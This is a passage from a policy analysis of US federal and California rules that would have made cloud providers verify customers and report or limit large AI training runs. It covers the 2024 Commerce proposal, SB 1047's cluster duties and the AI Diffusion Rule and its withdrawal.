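In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of every foreign customer and report any that trained certain large AI models. Egan and Heim had recommended similar checks the year before, but only for customers with enough compute to train a frontier model. The department's proposal never took effect. Because it grew out of a 2021 order against foreign hackers, it covered far more customers than enforcing a training limit would require, but left out most American developers.

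### How a rule about hackers came to cover AI

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, the day before he left office in January 2021. Trump (2021) explained in the order that foreign hackers were renting American servers to steal data and threaten critical infrastructure. They could move to new servers and destroy the evidence before officials obtained any records. They could also rent through foreign resellers of cloud capacity, which might not ask who the user was.

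The order gave the department 180 days to propose rules that would make IaaS providers verify foreign customers' identities. The department also had to propose a way to restrict accounts connected with hacking. The order doesn't mention AI. O'Brien (2021) said in *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien* that the order closed a long-standing security loophole. The law firm Wiley warned in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* that it could expand the government's ability to monitor internet users.

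The department missed the deadline. It asked for public comments in September 2021 but did not publish a draft rule until 29 January 2024. By then President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, which would also require providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that might be useful for hacking, and to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities. In a message to Congress, printed as *House Document 118-75*, Biden based both requirements on the national emergency over hacking that Trump had used in 2021. This probably explains why the reports covered models that could help hackers rather than large models in general.

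### Who the rule covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposes a rule for any "US person" that offers infrastructure as a service (IaaS). A US person is an American citizen or permanent resident, a company organised under American law, or anyone located in the United States. The rule defines IaaS broadly enough to include free trials, bare-metal servers and content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to their readers and are not used to train AI.

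A foreign customer is any customer that isn't a US person. An American company's account also falls under the rule if one of its beneficial owners is foreign. A beneficial owner is someone with substantial control or a 25% stake, the same test as in Egan and Heim's scheme. The American subsidiary of a foreign company with thousands of small shareholders might have no such owner, so its status would depend on the meaning of "substantial control", which the department asked the public to help define.

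The proposed rule didn't cover American developers without a foreign beneficial owner, however large their training runs. It therefore couldn't have helped enforce a cap on training by most of the leading developers that rent chips from cloud providers.

Foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies also fell outside the definition of a provider. Commenters had argued in 2021 that including them would go beyond Trump's order, and the department agreed. An American company could perhaps have served a foreign developer through a subsidiary abroad without identifying or reporting the developer, unless the subsidiary counted as a reseller of its parent's services.

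### Identity checks and records

Each provider would write its own customer identification programme to suit its size, its products and its risks. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would collect at least:

- the customer's name and address and, for a company, where it was organised and who its beneficial owners were;
- the means and source of payment, an e-mail address and a telephone number;
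- the places from which the customer would use the service, and the internet addresses it used, with the date and time of each access.

The provider would then verify the identities of the customer and its beneficial owners, through documents or other means, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who they were. Trump's order had also listed national identification numbers, but the department dropped them after commenters persuaded it that checking them was unnecessary and too burdensome.

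If a provider could not verify a customer's identity, its programme would have to specify when it would refuse or close the account, and whether the customer could use the service in the meantime under restrictions or closer monitoring. Providers would have to keep their records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it.

Every year, each provider would certify to the department that its programme met the rules. It would report how many foreign accounts it had not verified and describe the tools it used to detect hacking and large training runs. The department could inspect the programme and request an audit. TD Bank's failures show why audits would matter.

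A provider could be exempted from the identity checks if it ran an approved programme to detect and prevent abuse of its services. The department would consider whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and joined other companies in sharing data on suspicious activity. That could have encouraged providers to exchange the records needed to enforce a training limit when a developer uses several of them. Exempt providers would still have to report large training runs.

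### Resellers

American resellers would count as providers and have to follow the same rules, though they could adopt the programme of the company whose services they sold. The department had no direct authority over foreign resellers, so it put the duty on their American suppliers. Each supplier would have to make sure its foreign resellers ran an adequate identification programme, certify those programmes every year, and give the department a copy within ten days of a request.

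If a supplier had evidence that a foreign reseller wasn't checking its customers, or wasn't trying in good faith to prevent hacking, the proposed rule would require it to take steps to close the reseller's account. If the supplier knew the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. This would give the supplier a reason to take the reseller's conduct seriously, but the supplier would still depend largely on what the reseller told it about the final customers.

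### Which training runs a provider would report

A provider would have to file a report within 15 calendar days of a transaction that "results or could result" in a foreign person training a large model with potential uses in hacking. If the provider learned only later what a transaction involved, the 15 days would run from when it found out. A foreign reseller would report to its American supplier within 15 days, and the supplier would pass the report to the department within 30 days of the transaction.

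The draft describes the models only loosely. They are models that could help with tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities, tricking people into revealing passwords, or spreading disinformation. They must also either meet the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model", which has at least tens of billions of parameters, or have other "technical parameters of concern". The draft sets no compute threshold, although Biden's order had used one of 10^26 operations. The department planned to publish precise conditions later, possibly including an amount of compute.

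Four examples in the draft show how the duty would work:

| Situation | What follows |
|---|---|
| A foreign company signs a contract to train a qualifying model on an American provider's machines | The provider reports it |
| An American provider invests in a foreign company, partly by giving it cloud credits, and has reason to believe the company will use them to train such a model | The provider reports it |
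| An American company trains a smaller model for a foreign client, then learns during training that the model will qualify | The duty to report begins at that point |
| An American company trains a qualifying model for a foreign client on machines in another company's building | The company doing the training reports it, not the owner of the building |

The last example is useful for the leasing arrangements that developers increasingly prefer, because it relieves a landlord who may not know what the machines are doing of the duty to report. It doesn't settle who reports when one company owns the chips, another manages them and the foreign customer does its own training.

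A report would identify the customer and its beneficial owners and give the training run's estimated number of operations, expected start and end dates, and type of accelerator. It would also describe how the customer protected the model's weights and any security failures in the previous four years that had exposed weights or source code. Since signing a contract could start the 15-day reporting period, the government might learn of a 100-day run before it began.

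The draft rule borrowed its definition of "knowledge" from export controls, which includes being aware that something is highly probable and deliberately avoiding learning the facts. Providers didn't have to inspect customers' code, but one that rented 29,000 H100s to a foreign AI company could not plausibly claim to suspect nothing. Because providers would have to report training that "could" happen, their safest course would be to report every foreign customer with enough chips. The department would then have to work out which of them were training large models.

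### What Commerce could do about a customer

The draft gives the department two "special measures" for forbidding or restricting accounts. One would apply to everyone in a foreign country where significant numbers of people used or sold American cloud services for hacking. The other would apply to a particular foreign person with a pattern of such conduct. Before imposing either, the Commerce Secretary would consult other departments and weigh the harm to legitimate business and to American providers' competitive position. A measure would last up to a year unless the Secretary extended it.

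These powers were poorly suited to enforcing a training limit. A foreign company could train an enormous model without hacking anyone, and the report on that training would give the department no grounds for a special measure. Even against a known hacker, the measures would work slowly. According to the draft's introduction, they would take effect 30 days after publication, but the rule's text gives providers 180 days to comply. A 100-day training run could finish well before that deadline. The department could also review a provider's transactions, and prohibit some of them, under separate rules on technology supply chains, but that procedure has its own requirements.

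A provider risked much more by failing to report a customer than the customer risked by being reported. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which would cost $140 million to $210 million in rented compute, the maximum would be $280 million to $420 million. Wilful violations could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

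### What the rule would cost

The department estimated that the rule would cost American companies between about $270,000 and $172 million a year. The range is wide because the department didn't know how many companies resold cloud services. It counted about 25 direct providers. For its upper estimate, it added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, though it thought most of them didn't sell IaaS.

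The department also assumed that each company would open only 100 to 1,000 accounts a year that needed checking, at about 20 minutes and $39 each. That seems far too few for the largest clouds. At the department's rate, a provider with a million new foreign accounts a year would spend $39 million on these checks, more than a hundred times the low estimate for the whole industry. The department said it lacked the data to estimate the rule's benefits in dollars.

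A rule that covered only frontier training would cost much less. The department refused to exempt small companies because a hacker can cause serious damage from a single cheap server. But a small company can't host a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so a training rule could exempt nearly all of them.

### Objections and the department's answers

The department received 21 comments on its 2021 request and summarised them when it published the draft. Researchers and technology trade associations, including CCIA (2024), NetChoice (2024) and BSA (2024), responded to the draft.

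Several critics doubted that identity checks would stop hackers. Some commenters in 2021 said that skilled hackers would avoid verification. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supports the goal but argues that the proposal's deficiencies would make it ineffective. Researchers easily found anonymous shell companies, which supports this objection. The objection is weaker against the training reports, because a developer that needs thousands of accelerators has to negotiate a contract, whereas a hacker can rent a server with a stolen credit card.

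Most of the 2021 commenters also expected the checks to be burdensome. Providers had no common standard for what information to collect, and usually required little more than an e-mail address and a means of payment. Many commenters wanted to follow official best practices instead of the rules, while others opposed any exemptions, arguing that these would defeat the purpose of Trump's order. The department replied that many providers already collected most of the required information, and that each could design its own checks or apply for an exemption.

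Some commenters asked the department to respect European and Californian data-protection law, and others worried that the rule would disrupt negotiations over data flows between the United States and other countries. The department answered that those laws either didn't protect the information or allowed its collection for this purpose. The broader privacy concern is that the rule would have covered every foreigner who rented even a small server. Heim and colleagues could defend their monitoring proposal by pointing out that it affected only a few large companies, but the department couldn't defend its identity checks that way.

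The AI provisions also didn't specify what would trigger a report. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology supported the identity checks but urged the department to make the AI provisions clearer. The department left the technical conditions until later because AI was changing quickly and it would need to update them. This is a fair reason not to fix a number permanently, but the department could have proposed a starting figure. Without one, companies couldn't estimate the cost of reporting or judge whether the threshold was sensible.

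Commenters warned in 2021 that the threat of special measures would drive foreign customers to cloud companies based elsewhere. Feldgoise and Dohmen wanted BIS to hold back the AI monitoring rules until it had convinced allies to adopt complementary ones. The department's main concession was to consider American providers' competitive position before imposing a special measure. Customers who need ordinary servers have many alternatives to American providers. A developer that needs tens of thousands of fast chips has fewer, because American companies own most of the world's AI compute, but a provider in an allied country might still have enough for a training run near the threshold. Waiting for allies to adopt their own rules would make switching providers less attractive, but it would also let any reluctant ally delay the reports indefinitely.

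### The September 2024 proposal for developers and cluster owners

On 11 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a different rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, which would have covered American developers. The rule relied mainly on Biden's order and the Defense Production Act, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. US persons would have had to report to BIS every quarter if they were developing sufficiently large models, or acquiring or holding sufficiently large computing clusters.

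Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* gives the reporting thresholds as more than 10^26 operations for a model, and at least 10^20 operations per second for a cluster with links of 300 gigabits per second or faster. Companies would report their plans for the next six months, and BIS would then send follow-up questions. Companies with nothing to report in a quarter would have to confirm that, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

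| | January 2024 proposal | September 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Cloud providers | Developers and holders of large clusters |
| Whose training | Foreign customers' | US persons' |
| Trigger for a report | Technical conditions to follow later | 10^26 operations, or a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second |
| When | Within 15 days of the transaction | Every quarter, with plans for six months ahead |
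| Rented or owned chips | Rented only | Both |

The September proposal would have covered companies such as Google and Meta that train on their own chips, and its six-month outlook would have revealed most large runs before they started. But BIS would have depended on developers to report their own runs, and reports on clusters would have provided only a partial check. A cluster of 29,000 H100s can reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days but has less than a third of the computing speed at which clusters would have had to be reported, so a developer could have rented one that nobody had to report. If the developer was American, neither proposal would have required its cloud provider to report the run.

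### After the revocation of Executive Order 14110

Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. The revocation removed the basis for the training reports in the January 2024 proposal and one of the two main bases for the September proposal. BIS had not finalized the September proposal by November 2024, according to AGORA, and no final rule appears to have followed.

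The 2021 order appears to remain in force. A January 2025 presidential message to Congress, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, still treats it as part of the national emergency over hacking. In June 2025 Trump amended the rules under that emergency but left the emergency itself in place (Federal Register, 2025). But the 2021 order only instructs the Commerce Department to propose regulations, so it doesn't itself require cloud companies to check their customers.

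The January 2024 proposal has no legal force unless Commerce makes it final. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which matches proposed rules with final ones, lists no final version. Commerce could still use the 2021 order to require identity checks and record keeping, and to create the special measures. It might also be able to cover some resellers' customers, since the order mentions people who sublet cloud services. Commerce would need other authority, such as a new executive order or an act of Congress, to make providers report foreign customers' training runs.

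## California's SB 1047 and its duties for operators of computing clusters

In August 2024 California's legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), usually called SB 1047, which would have required cloud companies to check any customer with enough compute to train a very large AI model. Unlike the federal proposal of that January, it applied equally to American and foreign customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, and the frontier AI laws that followed have focused on developers.

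Most of SB 1047 applied to AI developers. Before training a "covered model", a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Section 22604 contained separate duties for anyone operating a computing cluster.

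### Which clusters and customers the bill covered

The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of machines that could be used to train AI, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. As in the 2023 federal order, reaching that speed took about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The definition didn't specify a numerical precision, so an official who counted 8-bit operations could have applied it to a cluster of about 50,000 H100s.

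The bill's definition of a computing cluster depended on the size of the whole cluster, not the customer's share of it. A company with 100,000 connected H100s would have had to check a customer that rented 29,000 of them, but a company whose largest cluster had 40,000 would have had no duties. A company with several such clusters might also have been exempt if the links between them were slow enough, even if one customer rented them all. The threshold would have covered the largest providers but missed some neoclouds that could host a frontier training run.

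An operator's duties began when a customer used enough compute to train a covered model. Until 2027, there were two kinds of covered model:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices;
- a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

From 2027, a state agency would have set the compute thresholds, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar amounts, apart from adjustments for inflation. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes roughly 70 million H100-hours, so it would have dropped out of the first category if an H100 cost less than about $1.43 an hour. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that falling costs might require a new law.

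Like Egan and Heim's scheme, the bill didn't specify the period over which an operator should add up a customer's compute. The fine-tuning threshold was even harder to apply because, as with Scher and colleagues' limit on further training, an operator can't easily tell which model a customer started from.

### What an operator had to do

The final text required written policies for each of these tasks:

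- recording the customer's identity, e-mail address, telephone number, means and source of payment, and business purpose;
- assessing whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- keeping the internet addresses from which the customer used or administered the cluster, with dates and times;
- keeping records of all this for seven years and giving them to the state's attorney general on request;
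- being able to shut down promptly any resources that the customer used to train or run models.

If a customer repeatedly used this much compute, the operator would also have had to validate the customer's information and repeat the assessment before each use. This rule would have worked for a customer that rented a cluster for one project at a time. The meaning of "each use" is less clear for a developer that reserves a whole data center for years and starts training runs without asking the operator.

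The checks were lighter than those Egan and Heim had proposed a year earlier. An operator didn't have to identify the customer's beneficial owners. It didn't have to report large training runs either, so the attorney general would have needed some other reason to ask for the records.

The shutdown duty is the part of the bill most relevant to a cap on training, but it only required operators to be able to shut a customer down and didn't say when they had to do so. The Assembly committee stressed that SB 1047 neither banned models above a compute threshold nor created a licensing system. An operator that discovered a customer training a covered model without a safety protocol could have kept serving that customer. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, and an operator with a shutdown procedure in place could presumably have complied quickly. A later law that did cap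 training could have used the same procedure.

The bill's penalties for operators were small, at most $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with a limit of $10 million for a group of related violations. A first fine would have been less than 0.04% of what a customer might pay to rent chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum was much higher, at 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model, or $14 million to $21 million for the same run. For an operator that only kept poor records, the main risks were bad publicity and legal costs.

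### How the clause changed in the legislature

State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the March 2024 version, and the Assembly committee's analysis shows the June amendments.

| | March 2024 | June 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator assesses | Whether the customer intends to deploy a covered model | Whether it intends to train one | Same as June |
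| When it checks again | Every year | Before each use by a repeat customer | Same as June |
| Ability to shut down | "In the event of an emergency" | For any resources used to train or run the customer's models | Same as June |
| Who can request records | A new Frontier Model Division or the attorney general | Same as March | The attorney general |
| Prices | Operator must publish a uniform price list | Same as March | No rule |
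| Maximum first penalty | 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour | Same as March | $50,000 for operators |

The June amendments made the clause much more useful for monitoring training. The March version had operators check for deployment, which could miss training runs because a developer can train a model on one company's chips and deploy it on another's. Its yearly checks were also too infrequent.

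The amendments also changed what "full shutdown" meant for developers. Supporters of open-weight models had feared that every model would need a built-in kill switch, which would be impossible to guarantee once other people had copies. The committee rewrote the definition to exclude copies that developers didn't control and to let developers put the shutdown capability in the hardware that trained or ran the model, which belongs to the cloud company when a developer rents its chips.

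The later changes mostly weakened the clause. They gave operators a separate, much lower scale of fines and removed the Frontier Model Division, whose specialist staff would have read operators' records. Anthropic was behind many of the amendments made in the Appropriations Committee, according to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*.

The price rule was meant to help small developers compete, through a published price list, rather than to limit training. One of the bill's sponsors, Economic Security California Action, complained that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled both cloud computing and large models, and could offer better prices to companies they favoured. The final clause omitted the price rule and dealt only with safety.

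### What critics said, and the replies

The Assembly committee's list of registered opponents in June 2024 included trade associations that speak for the industry, such as TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, but no individual cloud company. BSA opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. The opponents' arguments that the two committees quoted were mainly about developers: that the safety duties were vague, that developers would be liable for other people's misuse, and that startups would suffer.

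The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, called some of the bill's requirements impractical or even technically infeasible. This general objection fairly applies to cloud companies' duty to assess what a customer intends to do, since they have no proven way to catch a customer who lies.

The coalition also wanted California to follow federal guidance and avoid a patchwork of state rules. Wiener replied that California had to go first because it was doubtful that the White House and Congress would act together. The federal rule requiring cloud companies to check their customers never took effect, which supports his argument as it applies to those companies.

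Other critics worried about privacy, because operators would have to collect personal details they might otherwise never hold. The final text partly addressed this by letting operators ask corporate customers for company contact details instead of a named person's. This was reasonable for well-known developers, but it made the real owners of unknown companies harder to trace.

Wiener told the Senate committee that the customer checks would help prevent misuse by "malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries". In a hearing transcript published by CalMatters, he said they applied to anyone "buying up enough cloud space to develop these massive models". He added that nobody would need the government's permission to develop or release a model. The checks did not include a search for beneficial owners, so they were unlikely to expose a hostile government's front company. They were better suited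 to recording which known companies were training very large models and where.

### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) mentioned "those providing the computing power" once, when he described what the bill did. None of his stated reasons for the veto concerned cluster operators' duties.

Governor Gavin Newsom's main objection was that the bill selected models by their training cost and compute. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also said it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, while applying strict standards to even the basic functions of large systems. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. But he agreed with Senator Scott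 Wiener, the bill's author, that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and said a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did not act.

The objection to compute thresholds applies indirectly to the cluster duties, which used the same threshold, but it is stronger against the rules for developers. A developer can test a small model for dangerous abilities and knows where it plans to use the model. A cloud provider usually knows neither the model's abilities nor its planned use, so it has to rely on the amount of compute. Without a compute threshold, providers would have to check a vast number of small customers or rely on each customer's description of its own model.

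The duties would have affected hardly anyone at the time. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) found that no known model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations by the end of 2024, although about 20 had passed the EU's threshold of 10^25. They still thought SB 1047 could serve as a blueprint for future laws in California or elsewhere.

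### Who has duties under the laws that followed

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, which published its final report on frontier models in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, put the group's recommendations into law later that year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls it much narrower than SB 1047. According to an earlier analysis by the same committee, SB 53 relies on transparency: large developers must publish a safety protocol, and a transparency report for each model they release, but the law doesn't set standards for the protocol. SB 53 places no duties on compute providers. Newsom had not objected to the cluster clause, so its absence may simply reflect the new bill's focus on what developers disclose.

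New York's RAISE Act also puts its duties on large developers, who must have safety plans and report serious incidents. It doesn't require cloud companies to identify their customers or be able to shut them down. Illinois's SB 315 appears to take the same approach.

The EU's AI Act likewise regulates the developer. Once a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk, its developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, keep track of serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and hacking. A developer that rents chips will need its cloud company's help with security, but it has to arrange this by contract, because the Act doesn't require a company to help merely because it supplies the chips.

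Amazon, Google and Microsoft can fall under these laws when they train large models themselves. When they rent chips to another developer, the authorities have only that developer's account of the compute it used. SB 1047 would also have given California's attorney general access to the cloud company's records.

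## The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal in 2025

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS tried to control where companies could build large data centers for AI. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended licence requirements for advanced AI chips to every country. The rule exempted some buyers and rationed chips to others, depending on where they were based and how much American supervision they accepted. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

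### Three groups of countries

The rule (BIS, 2025) treated the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, most generously. Companies based and operating in those countries could receive chips without a licence after certifying how they would use them. BIS would normally refuse licences for Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. It would also refuse them to companies headquartered in those places that wanted chips elsewhere. The remaining countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, could buy limited quantities.

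BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives the 15,832 TPP listed by the National Law Review (2026). The table uses that figure to convert the limits for the rationed countries into numbers of H100s.

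| Who receives the chips | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One company, without a licence | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 |
| All licensed buyers in one country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if the government gives the US security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One approved "national" operator in one country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

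Once a country reached its limit, BIS would refuse further licences. A licence would generally last one year and cover only the chips in a purchase order, which would make it hard for buyers to hoard allowances.

These quantities would still have allowed large training runs. At 40% utilisation, 50,000 H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. The 1,700 that a company could buy without a licence would take about 17 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. But the limits were tight for a cloud company that wanted a large business in one of these countries, so it had a reason to seek special approval.

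### What approved operators received and accepted

BIS offered data center operators a status called "validated end user", which let them receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. A company headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply for universal status, which covered data centers anywhere outside Macau and the embargoed countries. A company with universal status could put no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft owned just under 3.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. With that many, the 7% cap would have let it put about 245,000 in a single country outside the allied group, nearly five times the ordinary national limit.

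Companies from any country not under embargo could apply for national status, but they needed a separate approval for each country where they operated. An approved company's chips would not count towards the country's limit. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed approval. This requirement would have helped with the leasing arrangements described earlier, in which it can be unclear who the provider is.

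In return, operators had to meet standards associated with the US government's highest security level for cloud services and pass an independent assessment every year. They needed round-the-clock guard patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. They also had to limit how fast data could leave any system that gave access to the weights of the most advanced models, to make the weights harder to steal.

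The rule would also have helped BIS track where chips were. It required operators to report twice a year on the number and type of chips at each facility. Those with universal status had to give 180 days' notice before chips went to a new data center, and 60 days' notice before moving them between countries. Applicants for national status had to explain how they would verify that chips stayed in the approved country. One method was to measure how long signals took to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers, since a long delay could mean the chips had moved.

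National operators had to give BIS a customer list twice a year. By comparing lists, BIS might have noticed a developer that rented from several operators to keep each part of a training run small. But the lists didn't have to show how much compute each customer used, so BIS would still have needed the operators' usage logs. Operators with universal status, which probably would have included the largest American cloud companies, didn't have to submit customer lists. Both kinds of operator had to keep records for five years and cooperate with audits.

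An operator that broke the conditions could lose its status in one country or worldwide, and BIS could refuse it more chips. The threat was serious for a growing company, because the national allowance was due to increase eightfold by 2027, but weaker for one that already had all the chips it wanted.

### Cloud training for companies from embargoed countries

BIS could restrict chip exports more easily than cloud services, which its earlier advice had said were not exports. According to the National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster*, BIS had acknowledged concern that China could use rented computing to get around the chip controls. The 2025 rule dealt with this partly by controlling the model's weights, which a customer would take away after training.

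The new control covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*). Exporting these weights required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse to companies based outside the United States and its 18 listed allies. The control also applied to weights produced abroad in data centers that used chips subject to American export controls.

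A Chinese company that trained such a model in Virginia would therefore need a licence to send the weights to China. BIS warned cloud providers that training a model of this size for a company from outside the allied group created a substantial risk of illegal export, and that the provider could be liable for helping. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for any required licence or tell the customer to do so.

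Without permission from BIS, approved operators could not train a model covered by the weights control, even in part, for a company based outside the allied group. For these customers, which included Indian as well as Chinese companies, the condition worked as a training cap that the cloud operator had to enforce.

The cap was high, however, and Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model that had exceeded it by the end of 2024. Approved operators could also rent customers chips for inference and let them fine-tune a covered model with up to 25% of its original training compute.

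Two exceptions weakened the control further. It did not apply to published weights, or to any closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published model. As open-weight models improved, developers could therefore train larger closed models without a licence. This made sense if the purpose was to protect abilities that nobody could yet download, but it would have worked badly as a permanent limit on training.

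### Arguments over the rule

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests against the AI Diffusion Rule from industry and from America's partners and allies. The rule limited chip sales in about 120 countries. It also imposed expensive security requirements on cloud companies and limited how much they could build abroad. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the rule's list of 18 allies, so it rationed chips to countries such as Poland and Portugal, both NATO members.

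The Trump administration made similar objections in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), saying the rule would stifle American innovation, burden companies and reduce dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Buyers who couldn't get American chips might also have bought Chinese ones, but only if China could supply enough good ones.

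The Biden administration argued in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the United States should not move this critical technology offshore, and that the world's AI should run on "American rails". It also said the rule would simplify licensing, since small orders would need no licence. BIS warned in its introduction to the rule that advanced models could help people develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, but it expected large benefits if trusted companies used them under secure conditions.

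Some law firms expected much of this reasoning to survive the change of president. In *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), Clifford Chance thought the rule had support in both parties and noted that Biden's officials said they had consulted the incoming administration. In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), Gibson Dunn expected the concerns behind the rule to keep motivating Trump's officials.

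The objections are strongest against the national limits, which restricted friendly countries whether or not their data centers were secure. But BIS would have struggled to keep supervising operators without those limits, because an operator that could buy as many chips as it wanted would have had little reason to give BIS its customer list or accept a ceiling on what its customers trained.

### The decision not to enforce the rule

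On 13 May 2025, Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS promised a replacement and a regulation formally repealing the rule, but did not publish the repeal until November 2026. In the meantime, according to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear which parts of the rule were still valid. Mayer Brown (2025) wrote that older licence requirements would still apply to chip exports to most Gulf states, but not to India or Malaysia.

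BIS therefore withdrew its offer to operators before the main security conditions were due to apply in January 2026. Nobody learned how many cloud companies would have accepted close supervision in return for more chips, or whether BIS could have kept up with the work. BIS had promised to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days, and would then have had to check data centers on several continents despite the staff shortage that Avellar and Grunewald describe.

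### When supplying compute could need a licence

On the day of the announcement, BIS also issued guidance on existing law. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covers AI training for companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. It identifies three activities that might need a licence:

- supplying advanced chips to a cloud company that will use them for such training;
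- changing the use or user of chips that a cloud company already has, so that they serve such training;
- providing support or services for such training as an American person or company.

In each case, the licence requirement depends on knowledge that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. "Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as in the January 2024 proposal. Training a large model for a Chinese customer does not by itself trigger the requirement.

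BIS also threatened to put foreign companies on the Entity List for helping to train models capable of supporting such uses, even if the companies had broken no rule. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) points out that this could punish companies that lacked the required knowledge. A foreign cloud company that depended on American chips would have reason to take the threat seriously, but it could not tell in advance which customers would lead BIS to list it.

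BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 warning signs for chip suppliers. Several are typical of front companies, including almost no online presence, an address at a law office, and no record of buying advanced chips before export controls began in October 2022. Others concern data centers that may lack the power or cooling to run the chips they have ordered. Another warning sign is a cloud company that cannot confirm that its users are headquartered outside China.

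BIS advised suppliers to check who owned new customers and to look more closely at data centers of 10 megawatts or more. At Colossus 2's efficiency, 10 megawatts could power about 11,600 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in roughly 250 days. BIS also encouraged suppliers to ask cloud companies to attest that they were not giving companies from embargoed countries access to advanced chips for AI training.

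That attestation covered much more than the licence requirement, because it made no exception for commercial models. But BIS only recommended it, and treated a refusal to sign as only a possible warning sign. Gibson Dunn, quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Chip Guidance Signals Aggressive Enforcement on the Way Law Firms Say* (2025), took the guidance to mean that BIS expected more careful checks from both chip suppliers and the cloud companies they supplied.

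### The gap for commercial rentals

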